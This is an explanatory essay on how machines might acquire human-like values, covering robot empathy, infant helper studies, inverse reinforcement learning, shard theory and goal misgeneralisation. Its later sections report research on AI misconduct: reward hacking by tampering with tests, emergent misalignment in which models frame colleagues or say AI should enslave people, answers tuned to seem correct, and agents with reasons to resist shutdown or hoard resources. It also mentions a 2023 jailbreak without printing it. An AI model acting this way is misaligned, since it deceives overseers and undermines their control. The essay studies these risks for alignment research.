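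Asada's group has built only a small part of this. Its soft touch sensor can distinguish rubbing from a hammer blow, because the force of a blow rises and falls more sharply. The group has also connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robotic child's head that can signal emotions with its face. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* notes, however, that robots that feel pain or empathy are still far off. Asada calls the generation of moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now.

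A robot can detect hammer blows without feeling pain, so the proposal raises the same question about feeling as Man and Damasio's soft machines. A more tractable problem is where the motive to help comes from. A robot that recognises another's pain from its own experience may still not help, like Yoshida and Man's cognitive Possessor, which knew its Partner was hungry but ate the food itself. In Asada's design, the motive has to come from the connection that makes another's pain unpleasant for the robot, which has the same function as w. Nagai's robot learned links between movements, and had access to both the sight of a movement and the command for it. To learn a link between feelings, a robot would need experiences in which its own pain regularly coincides with signs of someone else's. Parents might provide such experiences when they mirror a baby's distress, but a robot would need to be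 raised in the same way.

Empathy of this kind could also be selective. In the last of Asada's seven developmental stages, an agent controls its emotions differently towards its own group and towards outsiders, so completing all seven doesn't guarantee equal concern for everyone.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

If human development supplies some of this concern for others early in life, it might show in how infants react to kindness between strangers. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that it does. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper then pushed the climber up, or a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer. (Some arguments about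 machine values appeal to such findings, as the next section explains.)

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation for infants' preference for helpers. In the original videos, the climber bounced up and down after the helper pushed it to the top of the hill, and infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill. She found that the preference for helpers depended on the climber's gaze, from which an observer can infer what the climber is trying to do.

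Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

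The largest test came from ManyBabies4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories that included Hamlin, which used videos of the hill scene instead of live puppets. According to *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among infants who saw the social version, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. Judging from the total and the percentages, about 300 infants saw the social version, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 55%. A result close to the original is therefore outside the interval for this version of the test, though a slight preference remains possible. The journal published a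 correction to the article in 2025.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* later found that 11-month-olds looked longer at helpers. It suggests that other studies may have failed to find a preference for helpers because they used the hill scene or measured reaching. Scenes in which a character helps another get a ball back seem to produce larger effects, and reaching gives only one all-or-nothing choice per infant. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested older infants as well as changing the scene and the measure, so it can't confirm the claim about six-month-olds. The infants also didn't reliably judge characters that helped on one occasion and hindered on another.

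The failed replication gives researchers less reason to build a liking for helpers into a simulated six-month-old. It doesn't count against the finding that infants help adults at 14 months, because reaching for a helpful puppet and fetching a clothes peg are different behaviours. The prediction-error account of helping doesn't assume that six-month-olds like helpers, but the absence of that liking would be only weak evidence for the account, since infants could also start to care about other people between six and 14 months. To compare these explanations, researchers could show 14-month-olds an adult who fails to reach something and then clearly gives up. A child who wants to complete the action should still fetch the object, while a child who is concerned about the adult should be more likely to leave it if the adult no longer seems to want it.

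## Specifying, inferring and growing values

Yoshida and Man made one agent care about another by building that concern into its reward function. Designers can also let a machine infer values from what people do or say, or give it innate drives and let its values grow through experience and upbringing.

| Route | What designers supply | What the machine learns | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
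| Writing | An objective or a set of rules | How to achieve the objective or follow the rules | The text itself, before the machine runs |
| Inferring | Examples of behaviour or judgements, and an assumption about how people choose | The objective | Whether the objective predicts what people do in new situations |
| Growing | A body, innate drives and an upbringing | What to pursue, and how | How the machine behaves at each stage of its development |

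In practice, specifying, inferring and growing values overlap. For instance, someone has to write the formula for an innate drive, and people have to choose the examples from which a machine infers values.

### Writing the objective

A written objective covers only what its designers thought to include. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a very powerful AI whose only goal is for people to feel more pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin.

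If the designers measure pleasure from 0 to 10, an evening with friends might score 7 and the drug 10, so the objective would favour the drug. Most people would refuse it because they also care about friendship and running their own lives, which the objective omits. The designers could subtract 5 points for acting against someone's wishes, but the machine might then score highest by persuading people to want the drug. The designers would then have to define manipulation and add a penalty for it.

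Rules have a similar problem. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a human being. Kuniyoshi, in *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* (roughly, "Towards next-generation AI that truly benefits people"), asks what "harm" would mean to such a robot. An injection hurts a child but protects her from disease. The rule gives the robot the word "harm", but the robot still has to connect it to events in the world, which is Harnad's symbol grounding problem again.

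### Inferring the objective from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward and learns how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In a common version, the reward for a course of action a is a weighted sum of its features,

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …,

where φ₁ might count the meals a cook serves and φ₂ the ingredients she gives away. The weights θ are unknown. The method assumes that people usually choose actions with a higher reward, but not always, so the probability of choosing a is

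P(a) = e^R(a) / Σ e^R(b),

where the sum covers every available action b. The learner then adjusts each weight by

Δθₖ = η(observed φₖ − predicted φₖ).

If cooks give away more ingredients than the current weights predict, the weight on giving rises. The adjustments stop when the predicted behaviour matches the recorded behaviour on every feature.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to study whether a machine could learn how altruistic a group of people is by watching them play. The team, which included the computer scientist Rajesh Rao and the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, took its inspiration from children. I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* cites earlier research in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more inclined to be altruistic than those from other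 backgrounds. Meltzoff's explanation is that parents show children how to share and care for others, as well as drilling them in particular tasks.

The participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a cook earns 10 points for every soup made from three onions. The participant's cook stood close to the onions, while a second cook had to walk much further for them. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time from a 60-second round. Participants did not know that a computer program controlled the second cook, which asked for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

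In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

A simplified calculation shows what inverse reinforcement learning does with such data. If each onion is a separate choice between cooking and sharing, the White participants shared 0.14 onions for every three they cooked. The formula then gives

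R(share) − R(cook) = ln(0.14 / 3) ≈ −3.065.

For the Latino participants the gap is ln(0.24 / 3), or about −2.526. Sharing is therefore worth about 0.54 units more to them, relative to cooking. We can't tell from this whether they cared more about the other cook or less about their own score, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice.

Oliveira and colleagues used whole sequences of play and several features, which provide more information. The rewards inferred from Latino and White participants both gave a high weight to onions in the participant's own pot. The Latino participants' reward gave more weight to an onion on the shared counter and to the other cook holding one. They then rearranged the kitchen in six ways, some of which made helping harder. In every layout, the agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more than the agent trained on White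 participants.

The agents also faced a different problem, in which one agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. Each pays expenses averaging 1.2 units per step, but the first earns about 1.25 units per step on average and the poorer one 0.25. At every step, the first agent can keep its money or donate one unit, and it loses a point whenever its balance reaches zero. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. Both trained agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the poorer agent had little.

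This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the researchers supplied the link between soup and money themselves. They decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource". They also didn't ask people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have donated more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would be culturally misaligned if those participants didn't donate more in the game.

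In the experiment's second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, and the program helped half of them. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. A minute of being helped made about as much difference as the participants' cultural background. A fixed group reward leaves out this effect, so a better model of the participants' values would have to include how other people had treated them.

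Even with perfect inference, a machine would learn what people do, which may not be what they think is right. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an AI could learn a group's prejudices this way, as children can acquire racial biases by watching adults. They suggest filtering what the machine learns and does, which would still require someone to write the filter.

### Feedback and principles in language models

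The companies behind the main language models in 2026 combine inference with written values. People compare two answers to the same request, and a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer. With only two options, A and B, the choice formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If people prefer answer A to answer B in 80% of comparisons, A's reward should be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's. The predicted reward then trains the language model.

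Companies also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls it a Model Spec. During training, a model can use such principles to criticise and revise its answers, or to judge answers in place of a person. People can read and dispute the principles, and the feedback helps show what they mean in particular cases.

Kuniyoshi calls training on human feedback a shallow control of outputs that can fail outside the range of the training data. His example is a 2023 attack in which researchers added a string of near-nonsense to a request and got ChatGPT to write bomb-making instructions it had refused to give. The attack shows that the safeguards of that time were brittle. Nobody has tested whether values grown through a body would be more robust, because no machine has such values.

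### Kuniyoshi's case for growing values

Kuniyoshi's alternative starts from the body. He extends embodiment to include internal organs, metabolism, mental processes and interactions with other agents, and calls this super-embodiment. The term appears in the title of a 2024 paper, *From Embodiment to Super-Embodiment*. In a 2025 keynote at a neuroscience conference, he presented super-embodiment as a way to align AI with people. His argument, pieced together from these sources and his 2019 article, has six steps.

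| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| 1. A body constrains everything an agent does, without dictating particular actions | Strong for movement |
| 2. Agents with similar bodies share these constraints, so they can make sense of one another | The first half follows from mechanics; Kuniyoshi reports no test of the second |
| 3. Learning through a body gives the mind a structure that reflects it | Some, from simulated body maps |
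| 4. Organs, metabolism and social life constrain an agent in a similar way | Some for metabolism, little for social life |
| 5. Emotion depends on sensing the organs, and values depend on emotion | Indirect evidence from people, none from a developing machine |
| 6. A machine with enough of this wider embodiment would develop morals like ours | None |

Robots that stand up provide some of the best evidence for the first step. The University of Tokyo's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind* describes a humanoid that got up from lying down by swinging its legs. Kuniyoshi's team had found that people get up in many different ways, but every successful movement passes through a narrow "gateway" at one moment. The robot needed precise control only near that point. Kuniyoshi also cites passive walkers, two-legged machines that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or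 a computer.

At the second step, the argument starts to become less convincing about morals. Kuniyoshi says that a robot whose body resembles ours can't behave in a totally bizarre way, and compares this to how we make sense of dogs. The resemblance may help people predict the robot's movements, but the geometry of its body doesn't rule out cruel ones, because stroking a cheek and slapping it both satisfy the equations that govern an arm's movement.

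Organs could help to fill this gap, because they make some states better for an agent than others. Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals ate differently when their metabolism changed, and Kuniyoshi's group has modelled how the lungs and heart influence the cortex through the brainstem. Kuniyoshi links such signals to morals through the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead that responds to both beauty and moral goodness. Damage to it can change people's moral judgements. He also notes that immoral acts can provoke disgust and even nausea. These findings suggest that feeling plays a part in moral judgement, but one brain region can contribute to many kinds of evaluation, and the findings don't show that a machine with the right organs would come to judge as we do.

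Kuniyoshi is also encouraged by studies in which infants who cannot yet talk seem to favour those who defend victims, though the large replication of the helper experiment shows how uncertain such findings can be. In his slides, he describes the path from the body to moral judgement as an unsolved problem and his account of it as the outline of a hypothesis.

A strong objection is that people with the same kind of body behave differently. The two groups in the onion game shared at different rates, and being helped changed how much people shared. So even if a human body is necessary for human values, upbringing and circumstances also matter. Kuniyoshi can accept this, since super-embodiment includes social life. But social life, unlike bones, doesn't constrain everyone in the same way, so the argument loses the feature that made embodiment attractive.

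Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose a similar extension for models that process images as well as text. They want these models to represent and regulate internal states, such as an artificial equivalent of hunger, and suggest that safe behaviour could emerge if people and machines were sensitive to each other's states. They cite the finding that agents helped each other only when their needs were coupled. This supports the suggestion about mutual sensitivity, but it also means that having needs was not enough to make the agents help each other.

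### Byrnes on innate social drives

Byrnes thinks designers most need to understand the coupling. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain has two systems. A learning system starts with little knowledge and improves with experience, while a mostly hardwired steering system supplies the goals and rewards that direct the learning. Byrnes wants to work out which innate rewards make people kind, and to build edited versions of them into a future AI that learns as the brain does.

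Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, proposes that one brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. Approval Reward makes it feel good when a friend thinks well of us. The other two reverse these effects for enemies, so that their suffering feels good and we want to provoke them. Byrnes would leave these two out of an AI. He calls his account of the circuit a sketch, and he hasn't tested this hypothesis about the brain in a machine.

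He also suggests how people can care about someone out of sight. If an animal's brain produced a bad signal only when a spider was in view, the animal would soon learn to get rid of the signal by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain prevents this by learning to predict the signal from related thoughts, so that merely believing a spider is nearby feels bad. In the same way, believing that an absent friend is suffering can trigger Sympathy Reward.

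Sympathy has drawbacks as a foundation for values. It gives people a reason to look away from suffering, as some of Batson's participants did by leaving. An AI motivated by sympathy alone would also end up drugging everyone again, because sympathy rewards only how other people feel. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counteract this by making an AI take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes. But he expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, since people react to how it comes across. A very capable AI might also be certain that nobody would catch it lying. Byrnes believes pride in honesty can survive such an imbalance of power, but that it won't do so automatically.

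The strength of each drive also matters. Very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so Byrnes infers that a useful range lies in between, though he doesn't know where. Among Yoshida and Man's agents, a Possessor as hungry as its Partner keeps the food at the study's weight of 0.5, but would give it away at any weight above 1.

Byrnes and Kuniyoshi both want to learn from human development, but they disagree about what makes motives human. Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* argues that programmers could give a brain-like AI any innate drive they liked, such as a drive to predict stock prices correctly. He expects radically non-human motives unless people work to prevent them. Sociopathy gives his view some support. People with the condition have ordinary human bodies, and in the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment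 is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes it mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. However, he agrees that social drives might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up in a human body and culture.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how reinforcement produces human values. When a toddler drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink. After enough repetitions, the sight of juice makes her reach for it. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence on decisions a shard. In their theory, each shard is active only in certain situations, and a person's values consist of many shards that push towards different actions.

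Suppose the sight of a biscuit pushes a child towards eating it with a strength of 2, and the sight of her hungry brother pushes her towards sharing with a strength of 3. She will share the biscuit when he is in the room and eat it when he isn't. Her concern for him becomes a lasting priority only if other situations also activate it, such as merely thinking about him.

According to shard theory, reward shapes what an agent wants but is not necessarily what it wants. A robot like SAIL, whose sitter pressed "good" whenever the robot touched a toy, might come to want toys and have no interest in taping down the button, or it might come to want the button presses. On this theory, the outcome depends on what the robot was attending to when the rewards arrived, so the robot's upbringing matters as much as the choice of reward.

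Byrnes gives a similar account of how desires form. He thinks that when a person is rewarded, what they were just thinking about starts to seem good in itself. But he holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. Shard theorists put more emphasis on an agent's ability to protect its existing values. For example, someone who loves her family may refuse an addictive drug because she foresees that it would change what she cares about.

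Researchers could investigate this difference by training one of Yoshida and Man's agents to feed its partner, then setting the coupling to zero and letting the agent keep learning. Byrnes's account implies the feeding would fade. Shard theory probably implies the same, because such a simple agent can't foresee how learning will change it. A decisive test would need an agent that can predict its own future behaviour and choose which experiences to have.

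### Emergent machine ethics

Hiroshi Yamakawa promotes emergent machine ethics, a field that studies how AI systems might form and revise ethical views on their own. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) suggests that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He argues that it makes sense to proceed as if this were possible, because human efforts would be futile if it were not. This is a reason to look for those conditions, but it is not evidence that they exist.

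Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents did not learn to help each other, which is a small piece of evidence against expecting benevolence to appear unaided. Yamakawa combines convergence with alignment, monitoring and layers of control.

His approach differs from Kuniyoshi's in that the machines need not resemble people, and from Byrnes's in that people would not choose all the motives in advance. This makes the results harder to check. If an AI revises its ethics, people need their own standard for judging whether the revision is an improvement, and they would have to write that standard down or infer it from human judgements.

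### What the developmental experiments add

The same reward can produce different behaviour in different bodies, as it did in Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals, so a designer who checks only the reward formula will miss part of what determines the behaviour. The homeostatic experiments also suggest that a set point would be useful in some objectives, because the reward stops increasing once there is enough of something. An AI that sought a moderate amount of pleasure for everyone would have less reason to drug people, though it would still ignore their other values.

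Bodies and habits produce orderly behaviour, which a learner that infers values from behaviour will mistake for values if it doesn't model those causes. Kuniyoshi's twelve-legged robot moved away from a wall without any reward, but an inverse reinforcement learner could explain its movements by a preference for open floor. The same learner could infer that an infant who makes the A-not-B error prefers to search at A, when she is probably repeating a recent movement. To check an inferred preference, researchers could change what the body makes easy, as Smith and colleagues did when they stood the infants up.

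Experiments have produced several parts of the third route separately. Bodily needs can make an agent value food, curiosity can lead it to new activities, and coupled needs can make it feed a partner. Designers supplied the starting drive in each case, and no experiment has shown a machine developing concern for others when nothing in its reward or training favoured that concern. Identical designs can also turn out differently, as Tinker's crane robots did when they had to learn exceptions. If values grow in a similar way, designers will learn little about other machines of the same design by testing one, and will have to examine each machine as it develops.

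## Where learned values depart from the intended ones

A machine that develops its own values may end up with values that nobody wanted. Some mistakes would come from the drives that designers choose at the start. Others might not show until the machine is stronger and has left the people who raised it.

### Drives are specifications too

Designers still have to specify a machine's drives, even when letting it develop its own values is meant to spare them from listing everything it should care about. Yoshida and Man, for example, decided that one agent's hunger should matter to another, and they set its weight at 0.5 without trying other weights.

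In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) varied the weight, λ, that a partner's distress has in an agent's prediction of its own internal state. The agents use these predictions to plan, but they follow a hand-written controller and don't learn. In a one-step task, an agent with an energy of 0.55 (on a scale from 0 to 1) has a piece of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent passes the food on only if λ is above about 0.91. In a longer task, the agent fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it to a partner at the other end at every weight tested from 0.25 to 1. But when Sanyal made survival more demanding, the agent failed to rescue its partner at any weight.

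With a weight of 0.5, this agent helps in the easy corridor but not in the harder corridor or the one-step task. It may be unable to help in the harder corridor, since it plans only ten steps ahead and the rescue took nine steps even in the easy one. Whatever the reason, a designer who had tuned the weight in the easy corridor would wrongly expect the agent to help in the other two tasks.

Supporters of this route can reply that a few drives are easier to state than all of human values. Results from the easy corridor support them, because any weight within a fourfold range worked. But designers have to choose more than one number. If a household robot gives each of ten people a weight of 0.5, their combined needs count five times as much as its own, whereas if it divides 0.5 among them, each person counts for only 0.05. Designers also have to decide what counts as a need. An agent coupled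 only to its partner's energy will feed a lonely partner but do nothing about the loneliness. A short specification also leaves more for the agent to learn, and it can learn the wrong things.

To find such mistakes, researchers can vary the weight and the surroundings together and look for where behaviour changes. They can also check whether the agent is responding to its partner's need or has only learned a routine of delivering food. When Sanyal fed the agent a false reading of its partner's energy, the agent stopped helping, while a sham intervention did not change its behaviour.

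### Goals that coincide only in training

Even when the reward is right, an agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The report distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which people give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment the report cites, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct.

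The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching it and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

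To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d that serve no goal.

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is, on average, greater than p_device. Unlike an agent that gets stuck against a wall, one that runs expertly past the coin can still play and is using that ability for something else.

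In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food or love. Growing values in a machine depends on the same process. The result can be welcome, as when a baby comes to love the person who feeds her and so acquires a value that goes beyond her hunger.

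Yoshida and Man's agents may have learned to carry food to one end of the row environment rather than to feed the Partner. The Partner was always at that end, so the two behaviours were the same, and the Possessor's inputs did not include the Partner's position. Researchers could add that input, train the agent as before, and then move the Partner to see which behaviour it had learned.

More varied training can help. The CoinRun agent improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them wherever they were. A robot raised in a home might get this kind of variety without anyone arranging it, because people and toys move around. But the original CoinRun levels already differed in layout, and this didn't prevent the failure. The variety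 has to separate the intended goal from whatever coincides with it, so somebody has to notice the coincidence.

Which goal an agent will learn is also hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained one to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour. Brown and Young found that agents in similar mazes tended to follow shape more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The training rewards favoured neither colour nor shape, so only a test that separated the two could reveal what the agents had learned.

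### When cheating spreads

An agent is reward hacking when it exploits a loophole to earn its reward without doing the task. A language model might do this by tampering with the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in its coding exercises also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes two main versions. In one, the instructions explained the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but the models earned rewards if they did. All four learned to cheat. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes, and only two of the four went on to cheat.

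The wider misconduct was less consistent. Among the models that learned to cheat from the documents, the overall misconduct score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that score came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time. For the smaller of the two models, it isn't clear that cheating caused the misconduct, because a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed had also begun to misbehave slightly. In two of the four models, reading the documents increased misconduct before any reward was involved.

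OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found a limited effect. Two models trained to cheat became more deceptive on most of the tests, but both scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment. Training a model to cheat can evidently change its other behaviour, but how much depends on the model and the training.

Bad examples can have a similar effect without any reward. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and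 colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

If robots learn in this way, a carer who accidentally rewards one for hiding a broken cup could teach it to be dishonest in other situations too. But there is good reason to doubt that robots would learn this way, because language models are trained on many descriptions of dishonest characters, and a few bad acts may trigger a whole personality the model has already learned. A robot that starts with few abilities has no such personality to trigger, at least until it learns from people what cheats are like.

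A drive based on another's estimated hunger would still have loopholes. When Yoshida and Man's Possessor had to estimate its Partner's hunger from an expression, the estimate counted towards its drive, and feeding was the only way to improve the expression. A robot that could make a hungry person smile by telling jokes would lower its own drive without providing any food. Researchers could build in such a loophole, let one robot learn to use it, train another with the loophole closed, and then compare how the two behave elsewhere.

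### The same upbringing, different values

Tinker and colleagues found that the crane robots that had to learn two exceptions ended up with success rates on them ranging from 5% to 90%. Misconduct also varied between two language models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One framed a colleague in 65% of tests and the other in 39%. Sanyal's agents, which do not learn, behaved identically in 64 repeated runs.

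People also differ a great deal. In the onion-sharing game, the gap between the two cultural groups implies that individuals varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 onions per soup, which is more than either group shared on average. Some of this variation was chance, because a round lasted only a minute.

Unlike parents, engineers can raise many robots and copy the best one. This works well if they can tell which one is best. Suppose 80% of robots turn out well and always pass a certain test, and 10% of the others pass it too. A robot that passes still has a 2.4% chance (0.02 out of 0.82) of being bad. If a company makes a million copies of it, there is a 2.4% chance that all million are bad, whereas people vary enough that they don't all have the same fault.

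Testing a design, rather than a single robot, requires testing many robots. If ten robots all behave well, the design's true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. About 300 robots would all have to pass to lower that upper limit to 1%.

### Needs, survival and competition

Horibe and Yoshida describe avoiding death as the most fundamental goal of life, and propose building their "mortal agents" around it. In *Bounded Alignment*, a position paper without experiments, Minai (2025) also treats self-preservation as an intelligent agent's most basic drive. He expects more specific drives, such as seeking dominance, to develop from it. Such an agent would have reasons to compete with people for energy and to stop them from switching it off.

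Experiments with homeostatic agents have so far shown a milder kind of selfishness. In the food-sharing environment, Yoshida and Man set the Possessor's own drive at about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) when its energy was high and about 3 (−ln 0.05) when it was low. Eating always kept its energy high, while passing the food always risked lowering it. Without coupling, the Possessor therefore did best by eating every time, even when it was full and its Partner was starving. It had no opportunity to steal food.

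A machine doesn't need a body to have such motives. Langosco and colleagues note that a system pursuing almost any wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Bodily needs may be safer than many other goals, because a robot with a full battery gains nothing by charging it further.

An agent at its set point can still gain by protecting its supply. Suppose it faces a 1% chance, at every step, of a shortage that raises its drive to 1 for that step. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with the scale factor of 100 used earlier, this risk lowers the agent's expected total reward by 1 point, which is as much as one piece of food gives it at an energy of −0.1. The agent therefore has a reason to hoard, or to keep others away from its charger. But hoarding can gain it at most that 1 point, whereas an agent rewarded for every unit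 of energy it owns can always gain by taking more.

Under this formula, an agent switched off at its set point earns 0 from then on, slightly better than the −1 point it could expect if it kept running. A hungry agent would have some reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose the reward for its next meal. Regulating a body is therefore a different goal from staying alive, and designers can give an agent the first without rewarding survival for its own sake. It is less certain that a trained agent would keep the two goals separate, because staying alive and staying fed go together throughout its training, as the coin and the end of the level did.

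None of the homeostatic experiments described here included an off switch. Researchers could give a well-fed agent an off switch that it can disable and access to another agent's food, then vary the risk of shortages. If the agent takes more food as the risk rises, its needs explain this behaviour. If it disables the switch even when it is full and faces no shortages, it has probably learned to value survival itself.

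### A different body

Minai also argues that machines could have needs, weaknesses and ways of acting very unlike ours. They might have no family, might not age as animals do, and might copy or rapidly modify their own minds. We can guess why a bird flies away when we approach, because we run from danger too, but Minai thinks we might not be able to understand the motives of a very different machine. On this view, human-like drives would not be enough to give a machine human-like values, because the same drive would lead to different values in a different body.

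The simulated animals that ate differently when their metabolism changed are modest evidence for this. A larger problem may arise when a robot judges people's needs by its own. Suppose a robot's expression shows its hunger at full strength, while a person's shows only half. A person at −0.6 then looks to the robot like someone at −0.3. In the earlier example, with a coupling weight of 0.5, a Possessor at −0.2 passed its food only when its Partner was below −0.35. A robot at −0.2 would therefore keep its food, although it would have passed it if it had read the person correctly.

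Engineers could correct that error by training the robot on people's expressions and stated needs. Two agents can be coupled even if their bodies differ, because a robot that needs electricity can still have a drive that depends on whether someone is thirsty. The objection that their bodies differ is stronger against proposals such as Asada's, in which a robot understands another's pain by matching it to its own.

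Minai's remedy is to make machines more like animals in their drives and in how they process information, so that people and machines can understand one another. That might help, but similar drives would also bring the animal motives he warns about. To find out how much the body matters, researchers could keep the drives and upbringing the same and change one feature of the body at a time, such as how quickly it uses energy. They could then check whether the agent still helps when its partner needs it.

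### Exploration and the end of childhood

A curious robot explores before it has learned what people object to. The crane robot practised for 60,000 trials in an arena with nothing to break. If a robot in a kitchen broke something once in every 1,000 trials, it would break 60 things over the same number of trials. Curiosity could lead it to break more, since a falling glass produces many new sensations.

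Infants explore while they are too weak to do much damage, and engineers can copy this by limiting a robot's strength or training it in simulation. However, a weak robot may never learn that a hard push can break a cup, because its hardest push has much the same result as a gentle one until someone lifts the limit. Engineers should therefore raise the robot's strength in small steps and measure the damage it does to cheap, fragile objects before letting it near anything valuable.

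Minai warns that a machine which keeps learning could also lose its "factory settings" for good conduct, either gradually or by its own choice. He proposes teaching it values from the beginning, in stages that match its abilities, until it finds violating them intolerable. He compares this to a child who learns to avoid tantrums and is likely to become a more responsible adult. He accepts that even deeply held values can fail under stress or bad influences, as they do in people.

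Brown and Young came closest to testing this experimentally. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them to find a second object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. They scored every object using the same formula that turns people's choices between two answers into rewards for a language model. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was reached first more often in 90% of the others. The agents had formed fairly consistent preferences, although nobody had trained them to choose between objects.

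Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, which is encouraging if early values are meant to last. But they also interfered with new preferences when the second object shared a feature with the first. The agents then valued the second object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise.

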